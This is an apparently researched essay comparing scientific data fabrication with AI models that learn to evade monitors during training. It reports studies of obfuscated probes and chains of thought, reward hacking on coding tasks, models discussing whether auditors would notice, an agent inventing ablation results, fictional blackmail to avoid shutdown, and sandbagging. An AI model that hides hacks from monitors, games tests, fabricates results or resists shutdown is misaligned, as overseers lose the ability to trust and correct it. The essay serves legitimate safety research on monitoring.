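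Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, tested this proposal in a coding environment where models came to hard-code the test answers. Earlier experiments were more artificial because they rewarded models directly for harmful output. The paper distinguishes three outcomes. In the first, the model remains honest. In the second, called obfuscated activations, the model writes deceptive text while its activations change so that the probe no longer responds. In the third, called an obfuscated policy, the model writes a different kind of deceptive text, which the probe scores as honest.

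Activations became obfuscated whether or not the probe was part of the reward. Reinforcement learning itself changes a model's internal representations, so a probe fitted to the original model gradually stops working. This change does not count as adaptation because the probe did not cause it, and only the obfuscated policies were a response to the penalty.

The mathematics of training helps explain the difference. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that it writes the text $y$, $R(y)$ for the task reward and $q_\theta(y)$ for the probe's score. Training aims to raise the average of $R-\alpha q_\theta$, and the direction of steepest increase has two parts:

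$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\alpha q_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y)\big]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta q_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first part makes high-scoring texts more likely. The second changes the activations so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. Policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, treat the score as a fixed number and use only the first part. The penalty therefore encourages the model to write different text but not to disguise its activations.

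Honest models emerged when both the probe's penalty and another penalty, called KL regularisation, were high enough. KL regularisation deducts points according to how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Suppose that, before training, one answer in a thousand is a hack that the probe would miss. For a model that always gives such answers, the sum is at least $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the resulting penalty is about 1.4 points, more than the single point earned for passing the tests. With $\beta = 0.0001$, it is less than a thousandth of a point, too little to deter the hacks. The probe's penalty is still necessary because the original model may already produce many hacks that the probe can detect.

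This is the best evidence so far that training against a detector can work, and it comes from an experiment in which hacking arose without anyone directly rewarding deception. But strong KL regularisation may also slow the learning that the developers want. To find settings that produce honesty, they need a way to recognise honesty without relying on the probe, because an obfuscated model would get a low probe score too.

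### Runs with the same score and different behaviour

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) shows that a low monitor score can be misleading. Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in an adapted version of the Atlas environment with the weak KL penalty of 0.0001. Each programming problem had one visible test, which alone determined the reward, and a few held-out tests. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed at least one held-out test.

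Zhou and Tao first tried four monitors on 256 recorded answers. A probe had an AUROC of 0.775. Two others measured how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer, since a hard-coded answer is available from the start. Their AUROCs were 0.751 and 0.732. The fourth, a language model that read the reasoning and the code, did no better than guessing (0.505), so they did not use it in training. They trained three models against each of the other monitors, changing only the random seed.

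| Monitor used in training | Monitor's typical score at the end | Answers that were hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | – | 98% |
| Probe | Almost 0 | 95%, 96%, 97% |
| Early commitment, measured at five points | 0 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Early commitment, measured at one point | 0 | 9%, 13%, 93% |

The probe's scores were close to zero from the first recorded step, before the model could have learned to avoid it. The researchers had tested the probe on activations at the end of the code, but during training it read a later position, after an added question and answer about truthfulness, where it gave almost no signal. These three runs therefore provide no evidence about whether the model would adapt to a working probe.

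The other two monitors did respond to the model, but they measured when it settled on an answer, not whether the answer was honest. Runs with a typical score of zero had hacking rates from 9% to 94%, and only the held-out tests distinguished them. It is also unclear whether the penalties reduced hacking. Three of the six runs stayed at a low rate, but there was only one run without a monitor, and when hacking took over varied with the seed. With three runs in each of two groups, even a split of three against none would give a p-value of 0.1.

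### Probes outside the reward

An internal signal can be more useful if developers leave it out of the reward. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, from the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reproduces Baker's result with open models in two environments, one where an honest solution was possible and one where only a hack could earn the reward. In both, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while they continued to hack. But linear probes on the activations during that reasoning kept a high recall, meaning they still flagged most of the hacks.

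High recall alone does not make a probe usable, since a probe that flags everything also has perfect recall. But the result shows that information about a hack can remain in the activations after it has disappeared from the reasoning. This is compatible with the Atlas, where representations drifted until a frozen probe stopped working, because a model can still represent the hack in a form that only a newly fitted probe detects.

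The advantage would probably shrink if developers trained against the probes too. Zhou and Tao cite two 2025 studies, by Gupta and Jenner and by McGuinness and colleagues, in which evasion of one set of probes carried over to probes not used in training. A reserve probe is therefore weak protection if it resembles the first, just as a second statistical test adds little when the same change lets fabricated data pass both.

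### Training on cases like the test

A test can lose its value without anyone training against a monitor. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that Anthropic had found in models across the industry. In fictional ethical dilemmas, the models sometimes took extreme actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, all showing an assistant that did not misbehave. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which covered other situations.

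A different set of examples worked better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, a situation quite unlike the test. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples improved the test result as much as training on the large set of test-like examples, which had about 85 million tokens. The resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

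The models trained on test-like cases had learned to behave well in the same narrow range of situations that the test covered, and nothing suggests that they were hiding anything. Even so, anyone who saw only the 1% figure would have thought the model safer than it was, much as with obfuscation. Screening the training data is not a complete safeguard either. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

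### The dispute over training against monitors

Mowshowitz argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on what they learn from its reasoning or internals, and should save those other signals for finding out whether something has gone wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the argument before the experiments, warning in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, took Baker's result to mean that training against a fixed monitor will probably produce a model that hides its hacking. Baker and colleagues made a less absolute recommendation, that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of frontier models until they understand its effects.

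Other researchers would allow some training against monitors. They point out that developers already reward outputs that look good to a human or AI judge, which is also an imperfect monitor, and that this training has produced mostly helpful and honest models. They see no reason in principle to treat reasoning and activations differently from outputs. Training may be more likely to produce an honest solution than a hack that satisfies several strong and varied monitors, and developers can still reserve other monitors for evaluation.

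The kind of pressure also matters. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (Kaufmann et al., 2026) distinguishes cases by how the reward for the reasoning relates to the reward for the result. The two conflict if the reward for the result favors hacking and the reward for the reasoning favors not mentioning it. The model can then earn both by hacking without saying so. A reward for clear grammar in the reasoning creates no such conflict. Many of the experiments that produced obfuscation used conflicting rewards, so they are poor evidence about milder pressures. A developer might also respond to a flagged hack by fixing the faulty test, which removes the reward for hacking without putting pressure on the reasoning.

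Using a monitor to reject finished models is also different from using it as a penalty. Suppose that one training method in five produces a well-behaved model, and that a monitor passes 90% of the well-behaved models and 10% of the others. If a developer trains with a randomly chosen method and throws away any model that fails, the chance that a surviving model is well behaved is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}\approx 0.69$$

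If the developer trains every model against the monitor until it passes, and the badly behaved models learn to pass without changing their behavior, the figure stays at 20%.

Mowshowitz is wary even of this milder use. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until the monitor finds nothing also selects for what the monitor misses, though more slowly. Baker and colleagues raised the same concern about fixing only the loopholes the monitor had found, but they had no evidence that doing so had caused obfuscation.

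A rule against training on the reasoning also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is informative. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic pointed out that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its plans out of the reasoning. The experiments with penalties on final outputs show a more ordinary way for the rule to fail. On present evidence, research on training against monitors seems reasonable, but it seems unwise to train against the monitor used to decide whether to release the model. The Atlas shows that models can be honest under such training, but the runs by Zhou and Tao show that the score from the monitor used in training cannot confirm that they are.

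### When companies broke their own rule by accident

OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company graded it by mistake in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. A new automated system found the errors. OpenAI's analyses showed no clear loss in what a monitor could learn from the reasoning, though the company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

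Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed a draft in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. It mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that the model learned to leave out statements it rarely made. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. If the model had mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those, only about 15 attempts per million would have been penalised. OpenAI's measurements could have missed such a small effect, but with this much training, the penalty might still have taught the model to omit the statements. Redwood thought this unlikely, but nobody outside the company could check, and the review would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

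Anthropic made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the reward process had access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in around 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such incident. These cases show that developers sometimes fail to control which signals enter the reward, although the dispute over whether to train against monitors assumes that they can.

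### Measuring how much the reasoning reveals

Developers need a way to measure such damage in order to notice it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations to do this, covering 24 environments. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model has hacked a test. It depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that cannot read French.

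Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these evaluations, multiply the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags by the share of good behaviour that it leaves alone:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate}\times\text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because, if 95% of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would be 95% accurate without distinguishing hacks from other answers.

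Some of the evaluations use coding tasks with no legitimate solution, so any answer that passes the tests must be a hack. Others give the model a hint, or a reason to underperform, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that this changed the answer. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power.

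Monitorability did not fall noticeably during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. To check that their evaluations would catch a decline, Guan and colleagues trained some models with direct pressure on their reasoning, and the evaluations detected the resulting drop. These attempts were simple, however, and the evaluations might miss subtler obfuscation.

The evaluations can also give false alarms. In one large run, monitorability on a test of sandbagging (deliberately giving wrong answers) seemed to drop late in training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the drop to chance. The test compares 30 answers given with a reason to underperform and 30 given without one, then keeps the problems on which wrong answers were more common with the reason. Even when the reason has no effect, many problems show a small increase by chance.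 The monitor correctly finds no sandbagging on these problems, but the test counts that as a failure to detect it.

To correct this, they use 60% of the answers to choose the problems and the other 40% to measure monitorability, so that a chance increase in the first part does not carry over to the second. With this method, too few problems remained late in the run to report any result. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, but anyone who trusted the original figure might have concluded that it had learned to hide its sandbagging.

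Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that monitoring can fail on difficult prediction tasks even when a model needs its reasoning to reach the answer. Some researchers had hoped monitoring would be reliable in all such cases, but a model that needs to reason in text can still leave out facts that would be useful to a monitor. The paper proposes four levels of necessity rather than a yes or no, and demonstrates failures at the three lowest.

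### How well models control their reasoning

A model that can shape its reasoning at will could in principle make it look harmless. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were poor at controlling their reasoning. The researchers tested 13 models using a collection of more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word or using only lowercase letters. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the research paper, gives an example in which the model must solve a genetics problem without mentioning the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions of this kind 5% of the time.

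The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. One open model's score fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that somebody was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

The test uses following a harmless instruction as a stand-in for hiding misbehaviour, but a model might find one much easier than the other. Nobody had trained these models to do either. Baker's models became good at obfuscation through training, without being told to obfuscate, so a model that scores low on this test could still learn to do it if training penalised its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that direct pressure could still damage monitorability, and said it did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

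Forkast reports that the score rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, whose system card OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI also said that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. In one evaluation described by Gizmodo, telling Astra that a monitor was present could lead it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels had found more generally that knowledge of a monitor can by itself increase hiding.

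Forkast attributes Astra's less legible reasoning to recurrent depth, a design in which the model repeats some of its computation internally, where a reader of the text cannot follow it. The decline in legibility is not evidence that the model adapted to a monitor during training. Such a design could make a monitor ineffective even if developers never included the monitor's output in the reward. OpenAI responded by monitoring all of Astra's tool use in external deployment for signs of misalignment, which required significant computing power.

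In November 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposed that developers report on five conditions that monitoring depends on. The conditions form a chain, so the first to fail shows where the problem began. One warning sign is a shrinking gap between what a monitor catches when it reads the model's reasoning and what it catches from the actions alone.

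## How far the comparison between fabricators and trained models holds

When asked for raw data, some paper mills supplied uncropped "originals" of invented blots, and OpenAI's penalised coding models kept cheating while their reasoning looked harmless. In both cases a check changed the form of the misbehaviour without ending it. Criminologists use the term restrictive deterrence when human offenders respond to the risk of punishment by changing how they offend. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) extend the term to AI training, but only as an analogy, because they consider it unproven that the same mechanism is at work in AI systems and human offenders.

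### Intent

A mill that makes an uncropped blot knows that no experiment produced it. Training can arrive at concealment without any such knowledge. In experiments described in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models hit on some exploits by chance, received a reward and then used them more and more. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand contains a hidden hack, and that each round of training raises the odds of such an attempt by 10%. Hidden hacks then make up half of all attempts after about

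$$\frac{\ln 999}{\ln 1.1}\approx 72$$

rounds, although no single attempt involved a plan to evade anyone.

The same arithmetic can apply to scientists. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model authors who choose between research designed for acceptance and riskier exploratory work. If $x$ is the share who aim at acceptance and $D$ is how much better that pays, the share changes at the rate

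$$\dot{x}=x(1-x)D$$

For a constant positive $D$, the odds $x/(1-x)$ grow by a fixed percentage per unit of time, as the hacks did. Bad methods can therefore spread without deliberate misconduct, because the people who use them get published. This plausibly explains careless research, but it explains the forged blot poorly because somebody had to decide to make it.

Models may also show some awareness that they are cheating and could be caught. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Five models cheated, in 467 episodes altogether. Their written reasoning acknowledged the conflict in 97% of these episodes, and in 35% it discussed whether a grader or auditor would notice. We would call this intent in a person, but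 *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) warns against interpreting models this way. It compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language, which suffered from researcher bias and a lack of rigour. It finds the evidence on scheming too weak for strong claims in either direction. The warning predates Ozer and Nti's results but applies to them because a model's written reasoning need not reflect what produced its answer.

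Intent hardly matters when judging a check. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, and an editor who accepts forged blots has a weak check whatever the forger intended. Intent matters more when predicting what happens next. A paper mill can prepare for a check it has only read about, whereas selection during training responds only to checks that affect the reward. This difference becomes smaller if models can reason about monitors they never encountered in training, and the 35% figure is some evidence that they can.

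### Feedback and private practice

An author usually gets one verdict per submission, often without reasons. Suppose a fabricator has two ways of faking data, and editors accept 10% of manuscripts that use the first and 20% of those that use the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, the fabricator would have to submit about 200 manuscripts of each kind. At one a month, this would take 33 years, whereas a training run can score 400 attempts in a single step.

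A verdict is much more useful to a fabricator when it comes with reasons, as researchers who altered rejected trials before resubmitting them had found. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes similar behavior in an AI system that writes research papers. When an automated reviewer flagged a paper for having too few ablation studies (tests that remove one part of a system at a time to find out what it contributes), the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent data did not reliably prevent this unless it also had enough real results to report. A comment describing what was missing was enough to prompt the fabrication, without further training or a long series of attempts.

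Agents do not always respond to evaluation like this. In two case studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents started with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although 7 of 11 people had predicted p-hacking or cherry-picking. Some false numbers in agents' papers are also real results that the agent attached to the wrong experiment, which *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes from numbers that no experiment produced. Better record-keeping might prevent these misattributions, but a test for invented digits would miss them.

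Fabricators can run a published test as often as they like. A model in training cannot, because the developer runs the monitor and decides whether its score counts toward the reward. The two situations are most alike when a fabricator uses a language model. Taloni and colleagues revised the model's instructions a single time, using the faults they had found. If software ran the tests, this cycle could repeat without a person and give the fabricator graded feedback on as many attempts as they wanted. The model itself would still not change. Better instructions improve only the files made with them, while a habit acquired in training can carry over to other tasks. Researchers have demonstrated that the cycle works, but there is no documented case of a real fabricator using it.

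### The cost of a good fake

Requests for complete records work partly by making a convincing fake expensive. A fake can still be worthwhile when it costs as much as the real study, because the real study may not give the result its author needs. If a study costs €10,000 and one in four produces a publishable finding, each finding costs €40,000 on average, so faking one is cheaper unless forging the records costs more than that. Writing the paper is no longer much of an obstacle, since AI agents can produce a plausible new one in 30 minutes, according to *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*. Journals could also reduce the advantage of faking by accepting sound studies whatever they find, since each honest study would then be worth more.

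None of these drawbacks applies to a model. Training favors the kind of attempt that earns the reward more often. If an unflagged hack always earns the reward and a flagged one never does, honest work earns it more often as long as its success rate is higher than the monitor's miss rate. For a model that can solve 95% of its tasks honestly, a monitor that catches slightly more than 5% of hacks is enough. If the model can solve only 40%, the monitor has to catch more than 60%. A more capable model may therefore have less to gain from cheating on the same tasks, although developers tend to give it harder ones.

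A model also has to find a strategy before training can reinforce it. *The Most Forbidden Technique* points out that fooling the monitor is a harder solution to find than not cheating. But once a model has found a hack that the monitor misses, it can repeat the hack with no extra effort, whereas a forger has to produce new records for every study. The difficulty of evading a check therefore protects against fabricators for longer than it does against models.

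When a task has no honest solution, hacking earns more reward than honest work unless the monitor catches every hack. Ozer and Nti used tasks of this kind, though they tested models that were already trained, with no reward at stake. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its episodes and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every episode, but two Claude models never cheated in 240 episodes, so an impossible task evidently does not force a model to cheat. Ozer and Nti then added a sentence telling the models to follow the specification, leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict, and that this would be an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in 280 further episodes. This analysis was exploratory. The added sentence also both forbade the cheat and gave the models an honest alternative, so we can't tell which of the two mattered.

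### Goodhart's law

Both histories look like examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. The simplest appears when a basketball coach picks players by height alone and gets a tall team that isn't the best one. All four have plausible counterparts here:

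| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Fabricated data | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure matches the goal imperfectly, so top scores are partly luck | One of many drafts happens to pass | One of many training runs happens to look clean |
| Extremal | A relation that holds for ordinary values fails at extreme ones | The groups in an invented trial are more alike than chance allows | Training leads to text unlike anything the monitor learned from |
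| Causal | Changing the measure leaves the goal unchanged | Evenly spread final digits do not make the measurements real | Leaving a hack out of the reasoning does not remove the hack |
| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the measure on purpose | A mill forges an uncropped blot | A model plans around its monitor |

The last entry has the weakest evidence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not study adversarial manipulation because its models were not capable enough, and a model's mention of an auditor in its reasoning is only weak evidence of such manipulation.

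The law fits fabrication badly in one respect. It usually describes people who pursue a real goal through an imperfect measure until the measure no longer tracks the goal. An invented trial has no patients to begin with, so tailoring its data to the baseline test can make it harder to recognise but not less genuine. Many of the checks that fakes passed also had little power even before anyone could have targeted them.

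For trained models, the law is too sweeping. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a measure $M$ as the sum of the goal $G$ and an error. If the goal and the error follow independent bell curves with variances $a$ and $b$, and $a$ is the larger, then among cases that score above a very high threshold $m$ the average value of the goal is about

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\approx\frac{a}{a+b}\,m$$

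When $a$ is three times $b$, about three quarters of a very high score is real and the rest is error. Raising the threshold keeps improving the goal, even though the score becomes almost useless for ranking the cases that remain. When errors are occasionally enormous, the highest scores consist mostly of error, and in one example Majka and El-Mhamdi construct, the goal falls towards zero as the score rises. Their model has no adversary, and they call for studies of which kind of error is common in practice.

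A measure can also fail without becoming a target, as the probes in the Obfuscation Atlas did when the reward did not include their scores.

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts that authors will tailor their papers to any signal an automated reviewer uses, and thinks it unrealistic to aim for a reviewer that can't be gamed. She would still automate basic integrity checks, such as a search for invented citations, but would not treat signs of good practice as general measures of scientific quality. Developers could be similarly cautious about a monitor's score, since a clean score only rules out the signs of misbehavior that the monitor can detect.

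### What overseers can control

The evidence of adaptation is much better for models than for fabricators, mainly because researchers can repeat an experiment on a model with one detail changed. Ozer and Nti ran 600 episodes for $14.23, half of them with a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. An editor can't have the same author write the same paper twice, once expecting an audit and once not. Developers also have more access and control, since an editor sees only what the author sends, while a developer can choose a model's training tasks, read its activations and go back to an earlier version when a run goes wrong.

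*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes between evaluating work and evaluating the process that produced it. Journals mostly evaluate the work, but spreadsheets and audit trails show them some of the process. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of AI-written research, based on constructed examples, in which the auditor was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% of the time with records of the workflow.

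Greater control also creates a conflict of interest that journals mostly avoid. The company that trains a model keeps the logs, chooses the monitor and decides what to publish, and it benefits when the monitor finds nothing. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed one of four incidents in which Claude models had reached real outside systems. An editor knows much less about an author but usually has no stake in the author's success.

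### Punishment and reputation

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, make a detailed case for applying theories of deterrence to models. They start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 idea that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. They use "incentive" to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, and do not assume that a model consciously weighs anything. In their setup, one model solves problems and another audits the answers. If misbehaviour gains the solver 1 point, and getting caught leaves it 5 points worse off than an honest answer, honesty scores better on average whenever the auditor checks more than one answer in five.

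The auditor needs incentives too, which leads to an odd result. Suppose that it earns 10 points for catching a bad answer, that every audit costs 1 point, and that auditing an honest answer costs another 5. Auditing just breaks even when the share of honest answers is

$$\frac{10-1}{10+5}=0.6$$

If the auditor checks only when checking is worthwhile, doubling the solver's penalty halves auditing at equilibrium and leaves the share of honest answers at 60%. Busy editors might likewise check less if universities punished fraud more severely.

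This balance is unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards during training. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, they reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52%. But in the basic version of their theory an audit always exposes misbehaviour, so that version does not cover solvers that misbehave less visibly, as OpenAI's penalised models did. They expect that an auditor that keeps learning will prevent such evasion, whereas Mowshowitz thinks a changing monitor would have essentially the same effect as a fixed one. The drop in hallucinations doesn't settle this, because a hallucination is an error that need not involve concealment.

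Other writers doubt that deterrence carries over at all. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds that the incentives, monitoring and enforcement used to govern human agents have no simple counterpart for AI agents. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) explains that most deployed systems have no lasting interest in their own future, so sanctions have nothing to threaten. Developers could try to create such an interest, but a system that valued its own authority might hide its defects to keep that authority. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explores permanent identities that would make a bad reputation follow an agent and its makers. That could well restrain the makers, but it is unclear whether it would restrain the agent.

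A threat of punishment can stop someone who has never cheated, whereas a training penalty acts only on attempts that the monitor has flagged. The auditor notice in Ozer and Nti's experiment was closer to a threat. In the planned analysis, its effect was too uncertain to count as established. Ozer and Nti afterwards looked at individual models and found that the notice reduced cheating from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3, but had little or no effect on the other three models that cheated. Some models evidently respond to the prospect of review, even though no penalty follows. The evidence on deterrence is no better for human fabricators, since nobody knows how many people the disgrace of Stapel or Fujii deterred.

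### Which lessons transfer

The best-supported lesson for both research fraud and model training is to keep some checks out of the feedback loop. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend that developers separate the signals they penalise from the ones they monitor. The evidence is fairly strong for models, as in Zhou and Tao's runs, though much of it comes from small models. It is suggestive for surveys, where only one agent's designer had practised on the tests, and weaker for research data, because nobody has tried a held-out check on the refined data sets of Taloni and colleagues.

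Checking how a result was produced, as well as the result itself, is also useful against both human fabricators and AI systems. Missing records were decisive in the cases against Fujii and LaCour, and workflow records helped the auditor of AI-written research. These cases are good evidence that checking records exposes fakes whose makers had not prepared any. They are much weaker evidence that it would expose makers who have practised forging records, or models trained against a monitor that reads their logs.

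Accepting honest failure may help too, but the support is thin: one exploratory experiment with models and, for scientists, an argument from incentives.

Some remedies work only for journals or only for AI developers. KL regularisation, which helped to produce honest models in the Atlas, has no equivalent for journals, because they cannot control how an author learns. Developers have little reason to expect that punishment or disgrace will restrain a model, although this rests more on argument than on experiment. Developers can also keep their checks secret more easily than journals, whose rejections reveal something about what they check.

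The rate at which models learn to hide a hack also can't be used to estimate how many paper mills have learned to forge raw data, because that rate depends on the tasks and penalties that researchers chose.
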